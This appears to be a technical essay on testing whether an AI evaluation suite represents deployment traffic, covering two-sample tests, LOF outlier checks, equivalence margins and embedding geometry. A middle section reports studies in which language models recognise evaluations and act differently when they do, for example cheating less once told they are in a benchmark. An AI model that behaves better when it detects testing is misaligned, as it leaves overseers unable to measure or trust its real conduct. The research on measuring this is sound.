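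With this kernel, MMD² is the sum of the squared differences in shares, so it is insensitive to small gaps. If a suite replaced a kind that made up 1% of traffic with more coding prompts, MMD² would be 0.01² + 0.01² = 0.0002, far below the noise. In practice, kernels use distances between embeddings. Lopez-Paz and Oquab object that the user must choose the representation by hand and that the result is in units that are hard to interpret.

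**Classifier two-sample tests** avoid the second problem and part of the first. Lopez-Paz and Oquab describe five steps:

1. Label every prompt by the sample it came from, using equal numbers from each.
2. Shuffle the prompts and split them into a training set and a test set.
3. Train a classifier on the training set to predict the label.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test set.
5. Compare that accuracy with chance. If P = Q, the number of correct answers out of n follows a binomial distribution with probability 1/2, so the accuracy has a standard deviation of 1/(2√n).

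The best possible classifier for the coding suite would label every coding prompt "suite" and every other prompt "deployment". It would classify all the suite prompts and 30% of the deployment prompts correctly, for an accuracy of 65%. The best possible accuracy is always one half plus half the total variation distance between P and Q, so any classifier that does better than chance on fresh prompts gives an estimated lower bound on that distance.

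| Suite (coding / writing / medical) | Reported failure rate | Reversed LOF test finds a gap? | Best classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 / 20 / 10 (matches the traffic) | 3.1% | No | 50% |
| 80 / 20 / 0 | 1.2% | Yes | 55% |
| 92 / 5 / 3 | 1.6% | No | 61% |
| 100 / 0 / 0 | 1.0% | Yes | 65% |
| Equal thirds | 7.7% | No | 68% |

The classifier's accuracy does not track the error in the estimated failure rate. Of the four faulty suites, the 80/20/0 suite differs least from the traffic, but it has no medical prompts, so its estimate is nearly as bad as the coding suite's. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's power formula, even the best classifier would detect this suite's difference from the traffic only about 72% of the time with a test set of 500.

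The method did well in experiments on real text. The experiments compared how well several tests could distinguish machine-learning conference papers from different areas, such as deep learning and neuroscience, with 138 to 394 papers in the test set. A small neural network detected the difference every time for all five pairs of areas. The standard version of MMD detected it 88% to 100% of the time, and a faster version as little as 24% of the time. When both samples came from the same area, the neural network wrongly reported a difference 0.2% of the time.

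*Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) notes that classifier two-sample tests use part of the sample for training, which makes them a poor choice for small datasets, and that counting the classifier's right and wrong answers loses statistical power. Lopez-Paz and Oquab describe a trade-off in dividing the data, because a flexible classifier can find subtler differences but needs more training examples, which leaves fewer for the test.

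Unequal sample sizes can also hide a difference between the suite and deployment. If the company trains a classifier on 500 suite prompts, all about coding, and 10,000 deployment prompts, 7,000 of them about coding, then even a coding prompt is 14 times as likely to come from deployment. A classifier that minimises total errors will therefore label every prompt "deployment" and be right for 95% of them without distinguishing the two groups. *On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing* (2019) traces the problem to classifiers that minimise overall loss and suggests moving the cut-off. The company could label a prompt "suite" whenever its estimated probability of coming from the suite exceeds 4.8%, the suite's share of the pool. Coding prompts, at 500/7,500 or 6.7%, would then be labelled "suite", and the average of the two groups' accuracies would return to 65%.

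The classifier's probabilities also show where the two samples differ. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) points out that the odds a classifier assigns are, up to a known constant, the likelihood ratio between the samples. When the samples are the same size and f(x) is the estimated probability that prompt x comes from deployment, P(x)/Q(x) = f(x)/(1 − f(x)). For the suite with equal thirds, this ratio is 2.1 for coding, 0.6 for writing and 0.3 for medical prompts. Weighting the failure rates by these ratios gives (2.1 × 1% + 0.6 × 2% + 0.3 × 20%)/3 = 3.1%, the true rate. Reweighting cannot correct the coding suite, because it contains no medical prompts. Poor proportions are therefore less serious than poor coverage, provided the company can estimate the ratios well.

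A company that repeats any of these tests as new logs arrive also has to correct for repeated testing. In a simulation by Ackerman and colleagues, testing a growing sample 81 times at the 5% level produced at least one false alarm about 23% of the time, even though there was no real change. Their method raises the threshold over time to keep the false alarm rate constant.

### Models that can tell a test from real use

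Language models can often identify whether a transcript comes from an evaluation, an ability called evaluation awareness. Researchers mostly worry that a model will behave better when it recognises a test, but the ability also bears on representativeness. A model can serve as the classifier in a two-sample test without being trained for the task. If it separates evaluation transcripts from deployment transcripts better than chance, the two sets differ.

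*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) was the first systematic measurement of how well models distinguish evaluation from deployment. It tested nine frontier models on 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) reports that the best AUROC in that study was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools. *EvalDetectBench* has 413 evaluation and 333 deployment transcripts, with newer evaluations and more varied real use. Across the 12 models tested on it, AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three proprietary families scored highest.

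An AUROC of A implies that the total variation distance between the two sets is at least 1 − √(2(1 − A)). The AUROC of 0.76 therefore implies a distance of at least 0.31, which is about the distance between the coding suite and its traffic, and the AUROC of 0.89 implies at least 0.53.

Williams and colleagues found a much wider gap with OpenAI's private traffic. They had GPT-5.2 classify its own transcripts, and it labelled between 98.9% and 100% as evaluations in each of six groups of traditional tests, including coding, mathematics and scheming tests. It gave the same label to 5.38% of production conversations, so the distance is at least 0.93. When the researchers replayed real conversations through the model, it labelled 5.12% of the replayed conversations as evaluations, almost the same rate as for real traffic.

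GPT-5.2's reasoning suggested that it relied largely on obvious formatting cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Williams and colleagues add that the production conversations it misclassified as tests were mostly users trying out the model informally or asking for help with school assignments. Because students paste in their homework, real traffic contains items similar to exam questions. The item-level check could therefore flag nothing in a suite made entirely of exam questions, even if a classifier recognised nearly all of them as tests.

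A high AUROC can also reflect differences unrelated to the prompts. In EvalDetectBench, which model wrote a deployment transcript explained 11.25% of the variance in how test-like it seemed, and transcripts by Claude models looked more like real use to every judge. Regenerating up to nine of the last messages with a different model did not remove the effect. A company that wants to compare prompts should show the classifier only the prompts, or have the same model answer both sets. Li and colleagues assembled their deployment transcripts from public sources, so their AUROC is only a proxy for how well a classifier could separate tests from any one company's traffic.

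Low separation is harder to interpret, since a different detector might do better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 compares audit scenarios with real coding sessions using two methods. One uses probes to detect signs of awareness in the model's internal activations, and the other asks the model to rate how realistic a transcript seems. Both could pick out fully synthetic scenarios. The probes could not distinguish scenarios built from real sessions from the originals, but the ratings did better on these. The ratings, but not the probes, failed on invented scenarios that ran in a real coding environment. A company using only one method could therefore have declared different scenarios realistic depending on which method it chose.

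A model's failure to mention that it might be being tested is even weaker evidence that a suite represents deployment. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) tested probes on six open-weight models, using real user prompts from WildChat and prompts from an honesty benchmark. The probes' AUROC exceeded 0.7 at each model's best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to the benchmark prompts contained no sign that it suspected a test.

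More recent models seem to act on the difference between tests and real use more often. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's reviewers found internal signs of test awareness connected to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. These figures measure how often awareness affects a decision, not how well the model can tell tests from real use. cheema complains that Anthropic does not estimate the size or direction of the effect.

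A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) suggests how much a model's behaviour can change when it is told it is being tested. In a task designed to tempt models into cheating, Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs. With an added line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers a single environment. But if the effect is general, a suite whose mix of topics matched deployment would still misstate the failure rate whenever its prompts looked like a test, and reweighting the topics would not correct the error.

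## Why passing the test is not proof of representativeness

The LOF checks pass a suite unless the data give strong evidence of a mismatch with deployment. A pass can mean that any mismatch is small, or that the company had too little data to detect a large one.

Suppose the assistant's traffic is 70% coding, 20% writing and 10% medical, with failure rates of 1%, 2% and 20%. The company rejects its suite if a random sample of traffic of the same size would have less than a 5% chance of containing as few medical prompts as the suite does. A random sample of 28 prompts has a 5.2% chance of containing none, and a smaller sample has a higher chance. A suite of 28 prompts or fewer therefore always passes, even if it leaves out medical prompts, which the assistant fails most often.

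Now suppose the company generates a suite of a million prompts, with 10.2% about medicine and 69.8% about coding. The medical share is nearly seven standard errors too high, so a test for any difference will almost certainly reject the suite. Yet the failure rate on the suite is 3.14%, compared with a true rate of 3.1%.

Liu and Gandy (2026) note in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* that, because no model is exactly right, a goodness-of-fit test will always reject the model if the sample is large enough.

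If suites pass by default, a company also has an incentive to collect less data. For example, with only 99 calibration prompts, the item-level check would almost certainly pass a 500-prompt suite that included 50 messages in Morse code.

### Making "too different" the null hypothesis

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The company chooses a distance D between distributions and a margin θ, the smallest distance that would matter, and tests

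H₀: D(P, Q) ≥ θ against H₁: D(P, Q) < θ.

Rejecting this null hypothesis is evidence that P and Q are close. The company can also cap the probability of wrongly declaring them close at, say, 5%. Researchers first used such tests to check whether cheaper new drugs worked about as well as existing ones.

The simplest version uses two one-sided tests. Suppose the company wants the medical share of its suite's distribution to be within 3 percentage points of 10%. It tests whether the share could be 13% or more, then whether it could be 7% or less, and has to reject both at the 5% level. In practice, this means that a 90% confidence interval for the share must lie between 7% and 13%:

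| Suite | Medical prompts | 90% interval for the share | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 prompts | 10 | 5.1% to 14.9% | Not shown |
| 500 prompts | 50 | 7.8% to 12.2% | Yes |

Both suites have exactly the right share, but the smaller one no longer passes by default.

Liu and Gandy extend the idea from single numbers to whole distributions, using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) as the distance. One of their tests takes the MMD between the two samples and adds an allowance for sampling error, estimated by repeatedly resampling the data. The distributions count as equivalent only if the total is below θ. This works because the true distance cannot exceed the measured distance plus each sample's distance from the distribution it came from.

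Their other test assumes that the estimate of squared MMD follows a bell curve. It has more power than the resampling test, but when the margin is small it can lead to false findings of equivalence too often, because the bell curve is a poor approximation when P and Q are nearly the same. A company that wants to show a close match needs a small margin, so it should prefer the resampling test.

Liu and Gandy also suggest choosing θ from the data, as the smallest margin at which the resampling test would have a given power. But the margin then depends on how much data the company has, when it should depend on how large an error in the failure rate the company can accept.

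The company cannot turn the LOF check into an equivalence test by swapping the hypotheses. An equivalence test needs a distance that is small only when P and Q are close. LOF scores do not meet this requirement, because a suite made up entirely of typical fraud reports can have scores of about 1, so no cut-off on them would show that the suite is representative.

### How small the margin has to be

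The failure rates on P and Q can differ by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions. The same limit applies to average graded scores between 0 and 1, because an average score equals the probability of scoring above t, averaged over all t from 0 to 1.

For rare failures, this distance must be very small. If the suite's failure rate is 0.1% and the distance is 0.001, the deployment rate could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2%, so distinguishing a 0.1% failure rate from zero this way requires a distance below 0.001. If Q is the list of prompts in a 500-prompt suite, replacing one prompt with a different kind moves Q by 0.002, twice that limit.

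A suite could have a small maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) from deployment and still have a very different failure rate. MMD is the largest gap between a function's average on the suite and its average in deployment, among functions that are smooth enough under the chosen kernel. An assistant's failures may not be smooth in this sense, since slightly rewording a prompt can turn a refusal into a harmful answer.

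### A clean result with no link to deployment

Kaur's point that a clean result puts no limit on harm in deployment, unless some assumption links P to Q, can be shown with two regions of inputs. Let region A contain requests in languages that the suite's designers hardly considered, and suppose the assistant fails on all of them and on nothing else:

| | Share of Q | Share of P | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
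| Region A | 0.01% | 90% | 100% |
| Everything else | 99.99% | 10% | 0% |
| Overall failure rate | 0.01% | 90% | |

A suite of 520 prompts drawn from Q has about a 95% chance of containing nothing from A and therefore producing no failures. Kaur's 95% upper limit of 0.57% would then be correct for Q, but the failure rate in deployment is 90%. A larger suite would not help. With 100,000 prompts, the company would see about ten failures and measure the failure rate on Q quite accurately, but the failure rate in deployment could still be anything.

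The failure rate in deployment (P) can be linked to the rate on the suite's distribution (Q) if there is a limit on how under-represented any inputs are. If no set of inputs is more than c times as common in P as in Q, the failure rate on P is at most c times the rate on Q. With c = 3, a limit of 0.57% on Q becomes 1.7% on P. In the table, however, c is 9,000, which would put the limit on P above 100%.

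Passing the item-level check does not establish such a link. It suggests that Q puts little weight where P has none, but the limit on harm holds only if P puts little weight where Q has almost none. Even a perfect detector of strange prompts would pass the suite in this example.

A two-sample test would easily detect a gap of 90%. But if A made up only 0.5% of deployment, the deployment failure rate would still be 50 times the rate on Q, and a sample of 500 deployment prompts would typically contain only two or three from A, too few for the test to reject.

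### How many prompts a proof of closeness needs

*The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* (Canonne, Jain and colleagues, 2021) calculates how many samples are needed to tell whether two distributions are close or far apart, assuming each input belongs to one of K kinds. A "tolerant" test must accept distributions within a distance ε₁ of each other and reject those at least ε₂ apart. An ordinary test sets ε₁ to zero, so it only has to accept perfect matches. A company needs some tolerance because no suite matches its traffic exactly.

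When ε₂ is fixed and ε₁ is half of it, the number of samples grows almost as fast as the number of kinds. These figures leave out constant factors and the effect of the margin, so only their growth is meaningful:

| Kinds of input, K | Perfect match, P known (√K) | Perfect match, P sampled (K^(2/3)) | Tolerant test (K / ln K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 22 | 22 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 464 | 1,086 |
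| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 72,382 |

When P is known, there are 10,000 kinds and ε₂ = 0.1, a test can tolerate an ε₁ of about 0.01 without needing substantially more samples than a test for a perfect match.

Small margins require many more prompts. Suppose there are only 1,000 kinds of input, and the company wants to distinguish a total variation distance of 0.0005 from one of 0.001. The formula in Canonne and colleagues, which measures distance on a scale twice as large, gives on the order of ten million prompts. Even with only two equally common kinds, measuring one kind's share to within 0.1 percentage points takes nearly a million prompts.

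Measuring the failure rate directly on deployment traffic would take far fewer resources. Kaur calculates that if about 3,000 randomly chosen deployment prompts produced no failures, the deployment failure rate would be below 0.1% with 95% confidence.

### Why no test detects every mismatch

Suppose deployment contains a million equally common kinds of prompt, and the suite's distribution leaves out a random half of them. The total variation distance between the suite's distribution and deployment is then 0.5. If the assistant fails on exactly the missing half, its failure rate is 0% on the suite and 50% in deployment.

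A suite of 100 prompts gives almost no sign that half the kinds are missing. Whether the prompts come from all the kinds or only half, there is at least a 99% chance that all 100 are of different kinds. When they are all different, and nobody knows which half is missing, every possible list of kinds is equally likely in both cases, so the only clue is that repeats are slightly more common when half the kinds are missing. Any test with a 5% false alarm rate therefore has an average power of at most about 6%. Repeats become common only when the sample approaches √K prompts, or 1,000 here, which is why √K appears in the table.

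This example treats the kinds as unrelated, but embeddings place similar prompts close together. If density changes smoothly across the embedding space, prompts in one place also provide information about the places nearby. Arias-Castro, Pelletier and Saligrama (2016), in *Remember the Curse of Dimensionality*, showed how far smoothness helps. With m samples in d dimensions, the smallest difference that a test can reliably detect shrinks in proportion to

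m^(−2s/(4s + d)),

where s measures how smooth the densities are. For s = 1, which roughly means that density has a limited slope, halving the detectable difference requires multiplying the sample by 2^((4 + d)/2):

| Dimensions | Increase in sample size needed to halve the detectable difference |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 6 times |
| 10 | 128 times |
| 100 | about 4.5 million billion times |

The proof divides the space into small cells and moves some density from one part of each cell to another, in a direction chosen at random. The number of cells grows exponentially with the dimension d, so as d increases, most cells soon contain too few points to show which way the density moved. Because the directions are random, a test can't add up the evidence across cells. Arias-Castro and colleagues also show that if both distributions lie on the same lower-dimensional surface, the dimension of that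 surface replaces d, which can greatly reduce the number of samples needed.

### When a detector can learn what is strange

The item-level check is also difficult because LOF has to recognise strange prompts using a reference sample of only ordinary traffic. Machine-learning researchers call this out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues asked under what conditions a detector trained this way approaches the best possible accuracy as its data grow, whatever the strange inputs are.

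It has been proved that no detector trained only on ordinary messages can reliably identify strange ones for every pair of ordinary and strange distributions, because the two can overlap. Suppose both real customers and a faulty script send the message "test test". A detector can accept that message and miss the faulty script, or reject it and raise false alarms about real customers. The better choice depends on how common the strange messages are, which cannot be estimated from ordinary traffic alone.

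The journal version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), proves similar results for AUROC, which measures how well a detector ranks inputs. So the company can't avoid the problem by setting the threshold later.

Removing the overlap does not guarantee that detection will succeed, because infinitely many pairs of distributions fit any finite sample, and an input that is strange under one pair may be ordinary under another. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, disproved a conjecture from the 2022 paper about when detection would succeed without overlap. If 10% of inputs are strange, no method can guarantee an error rate below 9% across all non-overlapping pairs, and simply accepting every input already achieves 10%.

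Detection becomes possible with stronger assumptions. If strange inputs are always more than a known distance τ from every ordinary input, a detector can accept everything within τ of a reference point and reject the rest. This detector never accepts a strange input, and it rejects fewer ordinary ones as the reference sample grows. Garov and Chaudhuri show that detection can also be possible when the distributions of ordinary and strange inputs do not overlap and their densities are suitably smooth. Fang and colleagues note that a detector using nearest-neighbour distances succeeds when there is a gap like τ between ordinary and strange inputs and the inputs occupy a bounded region.

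A clear gap probably separates messages in Morse code from ordinary traffic, but there may be no such gap for a normal banking question with one manipulative sentence added. These theorems concern guarantees across many possible distributions, so they do not mean that LOF will perform badly on a particular company's prompts. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may work in practice because real data are less difficult than the worst cases, but a company that relies on this needs evidence that it holds for its own data.

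### What the company can still establish

Failing the test is still a good reason to look at the flagged prompts, because a suite drawn from ordinary traffic would fail only about 5% of the time if the calibration is sound. The company may find a formatting error, an outdated product name or a batch of prompts that no customer would send.

A pass is also informative if the company has specified the mismatch it is worried about. Suppose it wants to know whether medical prompts make up 5% of the suite's distribution instead of 10%. A test of that share with about 240 prompts would detect the shortfall 80% of the time. If the suite passed, the company could report that a suite with so few medical prompts would probably have failed. The number of dimensions in the embedding would not affect this calculation.

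Arias-Castro and colleagues acknowledge that tests can detect a difference in one fixed direction much more easily, but they object that there is seldom a good reason to single out a direction when both distributions are unknown. A company often has such a reason, such as a topic on which earlier models failed or a language it has just started to support. The objection still applies to mismatches that nobody thought of.

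The strongest reply to the sample-size results is that the suite has to match deployment only in ways that affect the score. If the assistant's failure rate depends only on a prompt's topic and language, not its wording, the company needs to compare only the share of prompts in each combination of topic and language. With three topics and five languages, that means comparing 15 shares rather than millions of possible prompts.

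The margin can also be wider if failure rates vary little. The gap between the two averages is at most the total variation distance multiplied by the difference between the highest and lowest failure rates of any kind of input. If the assistant fails on no more than 1% of inputs of any kind, a distance of 0.1 limits the gap to 0.1 percentage points. The general bound would require a distance of 0.001 to guarantee the same limit.

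Both shortcuts require the company to know about the assistant as well as its inputs. It must know which features affect failure, or how badly the assistant could do on kinds of prompt missing from the suite.

### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that researchers should judge runtime monitors, which reject inputs while a system is in use, by whether they catch the model's errors rather than unusual inputs. A monitor that looks for unusual inputs can reject an unfamiliar image that the model would have classified correctly and accept a familiar one that the model misclassifies.

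They tested this on image classifiers with 27 sets of unusual images and two neural networks, for 54 combinations. The images came from new classes, had changes such as blurring or extra brightness, or contained deliberate attacks. Because the researchers knew which images were unusual, they could simulate a perfect detector and count how many of the classifier's errors it caught.

Even when the unusual images came from new classes, which the classifier cannot label correctly, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of all errors in most cases, because the classifier also made mistakes on ordinary images. The detector missed a larger share in the experiments with altered images and attacks, where it also rejected many images that the classifier had labelled correctly. For example, brightening the images lowered accuracy by about 13%, but the classifier was still right more than 80% of the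 time.

The choice of goal also changed which real detector looked best. Of the six that Guérin and colleagues compared, Outside-the-Box was clearly the best at catching errors but did not stand out at catching unusual images.

The distinction also applies to test suites for language models, although language models are much more complex than image classifiers and checking a test suite is a different job from monitoring. A suite may give the wrong failure rate even if all its prompts are ordinary, and it may give the right one despite odd wording if that wording makes no difference to the assistant.

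Guérin and colleagues consider errors easy to use as the standard because their images come with correct labels. A bank's logs do not record which answers were wrong, so someone would have to judge them. If the bank had a large enough random sample of its traffic judged, it could estimate the deployment failure rate directly, without showing that its suite was representative.

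## What high-dimensional text embeddings do to the test

The points that Le Mailloux and colleagues tested differ greatly from embedded prompts. Experts chose the 130 genetic statistics because they respond to events such as population splits and mixing, and each statistic averages out much of the noise across thousands of sites in the genome. A prompt embedding may use 768, 3,072 or 4,096 coordinates to describe one short text. No expert chose these coordinates, and few have a meaning that anyone could name.

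### Distances that are nearly equal

Suppose the traffic forms a standard Gaussian cloud in d dimensions, so that each coordinate independently follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The squared distance between two random points is a sum of d terms, each with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of √8. The sum therefore has a mean of 2d and a standard deviation of √(8d). Taking the square root gives a distance of about √(2d), with a standard deviation close to 1 whatever d is. Distances grow with d but their spread does not, so the relative spread shrinks as 1/√(2d):

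| Dimensions | Typical distance | Relative spread | Best possible power against a shift of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 | 22% | 79% |
| 100 | 14.1 | 7% | 29% |
| 1,000 | 44.7 | 2.2% | 10% |
| 3,072 | 78.4 | 1.3% | 8% |

This is called concentration of distances, and it makes the nearest neighbour much less distinct from other points. With 1,000 reference points in 1,000 dimensions, a typical point is about 41.9 from its nearest neighbour and 44.7 from a randomly chosen reference point, a difference of only 6%.

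LOF is a ratio of averages of these nearly equal distances, so its values cluster around 1. In 1,000 dimensions, nearly all pairs are between 40.7 and 48.7 apart, which limits LOF to between about 0.84 and 1.2, by the reasoning of Breunig and colleagues' Lemma 1. A group of strange prompts would reach scikit-learn's default cut-off of 1.5 only if its centre were about 50 standard deviations from the centre of the traffic. At 4 standard deviations, its typical LOF would be about 1.004.

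The last column of the table gives the chance that a test at the 5% level, based on distance from the centre of the cloud, flags one prompt from that group. If the company knew the direction of the shift, it could test along that direction alone and flag 99% of such prompts in any number of dimensions. If it doesn't know, it has to add up evidence from every direction, and all but one contribute only noise. When every direction of shift is equally likely, no score has higher average power in this setting than distance from the centre, so the figures in the column are also upper limits on the average power of LOF and the kNN distance.

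### Why calibration does not reveal the problem

The item-level check uses ranks rather than a fixed cut-off, so crowded LOF values do not by themselves invalidate it. A score of 1.03 is significant if almost all calibration prompts score below it.

The false alarm rate also stays controlled in any number of dimensions, because exchangeability guarantees it for any score. If distance concentration left LOF with no information, a test at the 5% level would flag 5% of strange and ordinary prompts alike.

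A company could easily miss that its check has no power, because the natural way to verify the check is to run it on fresh traffic and confirm that it flags about 5%. A check with no power would also flag about 5% of that traffic, and it would pass almost any suite.

### Why real embeddings may fare better

Unlike standard Gaussian clouds, real embeddings have correlated coordinates, and the data may vary in far fewer directions than there are coordinates. The data's intrinsic dimension is the number of directions needed to describe this variation. A sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of two, even when rolled up in three-dimensional space.

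For a Gaussian cloud whose variances along its main directions are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, the same calculation as before gives a relative spread of 1/√(2D), where

D = (Σλ)² / Σλ².

D is one measure of effective dimension. If 20 directions have equal variance and the other 3,052 have none, D is 20 and the relative spread is 16%, the same as in 20 dimensions. Low effective dimension probably helps in the genetics case too. The human-like model has 17 parameters, so its simulated datasets should vary mainly in 17 or fewer directions, even though each has 130 statistics.

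The company can estimate D from its logs by measuring the distances between random pairs of prompts. If the distances average 1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.12, the relative spread is 10% and D is about 50. It should measure one topic at a time, since the gaps between topics widen the spread and make D look smaller than it is around any one prompt.

A low D is only partly good news. It describes where ordinary traffic varies, but doesn't show whether the embedding captures how strange prompts differ from that traffic.

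### Hubs

Concentration has a side effect called hubness. A few points, called hubs, appear in the nearest-neighbour lists of very many others, while some points appear in none. According to *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025), Radovanović and colleagues showed in 2010 that hubs occur in many kinds of dataset. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) finds that the imbalance grows with dimension and does not depend on one distribution.

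Hubs arise because a point slightly closer to the centre of a cloud is closer to almost every other point. In the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian example, a reference point two standard deviations nearer the centre than average is about 1.0 closer to the typical point, which is as large as the standard deviation of the distances. A point exactly at the centre would be about 31.6 from the other points, well below the usual nearest-neighbour distance of 41.9, so it would be the nearest neighbour of practically every point.

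*GICDM* (2026) measured hubness in image embeddings. In the mildest case, the most frequent 1% of points appeared in lists of five nearest neighbours more than four times as often as the average point, and 10% of points never appeared. Without hubness, the most frequent 1% would appear slightly more than twice as often as the average point, and fewer than 1% of points would never appear.

Text may be less prone to this. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) proves that hubs near the centre persist when distance is measured by the angle between embeddings, as is common for text. But it adds that real documents form separate clusters by topic. The centre of the whole collection may then lie outside every cluster, which weakens the effect. Each cluster can still have its own centre and hubs.

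Hubs don't change the false alarm rate, because calibration prompts and test prompts are scored against the same hubs, but they do make the scores depend on a small part of the reference sample. If a garbled message is a hub, its local density is used to compute the LOF of hundreds of prompts. The company can count how often each reference message appears as a neighbour and read the most frequent ones. It can also repeat the check with a fresh reference sample and see whether the same prompts fail.

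### How LOF and kNN distance perform on text

Three benchmarks have tested LOF on language-model embeddings, but none used an AI evaluation suite. They take texts that people have already sorted into classes, treat one or more classes as normal and another as outliers, and measure AUROC, the chance that an outlier gets a higher LOF score than a normal text.

*NLP-ADBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested outlier detectors on eight datasets of news, reviews, emotions and spam. It fitted the detectors to 70% of the normal texts, then used them to score the remaining 30% together with the anomalous texts. This resembles the item-level check, where the reference sample contains only traffic. With OpenAI's 3,072-dimensional embedding, LOF averaged 0.82, ranging from 0.616 for negative film reviews among positive ones to 0.956 for entertainment stories among other BBC news. With BERT, an older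 768-dimensional model, it averaged 0.69. The embedding with four times as many dimensions did much better, which suggests that what an embedding captures matters more than its number of dimensions.

*Text-ADBench* (Xiao and Fan, 2025) compared LOF with kNN distance on 12 datasets and 33 embeddings. Averaged across all datasets and embeddings, LOF scored 0.783 and kNN 0.777. LOF was ahead on eight datasets, but five of those came from DBpedia. When Xiao and Fan kept only the best embedding for each method and dataset, kNN led by 0.907 to 0.882, and they based their conclusion that kNN does best on average on this result. A company checking a suite cannot select the best embedding this way, because it would need prompts already labelled as strange. The two methods also used different neighbourhood sizes, with LOF using 30 neighbours and kNN using the distance to the third nearest.

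| Benchmark | Reference texts | Embedding | LOF | kNN distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Normal only | BERT | 0.69 | Not tested |
| Li and colleagues | Normal only | OpenAI, large | 0.82 | Not tested |
| Xiao and Fan | Normal only | Average of 33 | 0.783 | 0.777 |
| Xiao and Fan | Normal only | Best of 33 | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| Cao and colleagues | About 3% strange | OpenAI, large | 0.556 | 0.650 |

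The last row comes from *TAD-Bench* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which left the strange texts in the detectors' reference data. The effect on LOF is clearest for email spam, because TAD-Bench and NLP-ADBench both took the same 3,432 normal messages and 146 spam messages from one source and tested them with the same OpenAI embedding. LOF scored 0.926 in NLP-ADBench, where the reference data was clean, and 0.405 in TAD-Bench, where it included spam. The benchmarks cleaned the text differently, but the likeliest reason for the drop is that the spam forms compact clusters, as Cao and colleagues found. When spam was in the reference data, the spam messages became one another's neighbours, as a suite's prompts would if the company pooled them with its traffic. The same can happen if the logs contain test prompts, such as those staff typed while trying out the assistant, so the company has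 to remove them.

A detector with an AUROC of 0.82 has modest power. If the scores of normal and strange texts followed bell curves of equal width, a test at the 5% level would flag 36% of the strange texts. With an AUROC of 0.956 it would flag 78%, and with 0.616 it would flag 11%. To flag a single odd prompt in a suite of 500, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure requires a p-value of 0.0001 or less. At that threshold, the detector with an AUROC of 0.956 would flag the prompt only about 10% of the time, and the one with 0.82 less than 1% of the time.

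Earlier work on images found that LOF outperformed the Mahalanobis distance in high dimensions, but it gives no reason to prefer LOF to kNN distance, which it did not test. In *Why Out-of-distribution Detection in CNNs Does Not Like Mahalanobis*, Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2021) simulated two ordinary clusters and one strange cluster. In 1,000 dimensions, with 1,000 training points per cluster, the Mahalanobis distance did no better than guessing, while LOF kept an AUROC above 0.8. The Mahalanobis distance has to estimate how every pair of coordinates varies together, which means estimating about 500,000 numbers from 1,000 points. LOF and kNN distance both avoid this problem. On real photographs, LOF's advantage over the Mahalanobis distance was much smaller, 0.924 against 0.905 on one of the harder tasks.

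### When strange inputs score as more normal

When AUROC falls below 0.5, the outlier score tends to rank strange inputs as more ordinary than the ordinary ones, which is worse than low power.

*Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) used nine numbers per text to summarise how a small language model's internal representation of the text changes from layer to layer. It scored each text by its Mahalanobis distance from a reference set of ordinary texts. With ordinary tweets as the reference, the score's AUROC for detecting hateful tweets was 0.444 (95% interval 0.405 to 0.492), meaning that hateful tweets tended to score as less unusual than ordinary ones. A simple classifier trained on labelled examples reached 0.644 with the same nine numbers, so they did contain information that could help identify hateful tweets.

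The cause is that hateful tweets were more alike. For any group of points,

mean squared distance from the reference centre = (distance of the group's centre)² + spread around the group's own centre.

Suppose the ordinary texts are centred on the reference centre with a spread of 9, so their mean squared distance from it is 9. A strange group centred 1 unit away with a spread of only 6 has a mean squared distance of 1 + 6 = 7, so it is closer on average despite being off-centre. For the hateful tweets, the displaced centre added 0.38 to the mean squared distance and the tighter spread subtracted 2.08.

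Saghir then tested the explanation by moving the strange points away from their own centre until their spread matched that of the ordinary texts. This raised the AUROC for hateful tweets from 0.444 to 0.545. Matching the spread for spam, which had been more spread out than ordinary messages, lowered the AUROC from 0.742 to 0.636. Reversals also occurred with ironic tweets and, slightly, with toxic news comments (0.467). Ten further datasets gave five results clearly above chance, five inconclusive ones and no clear reversal. All the models had 4 billion parameters or fewer, so larger ones might behave differently.

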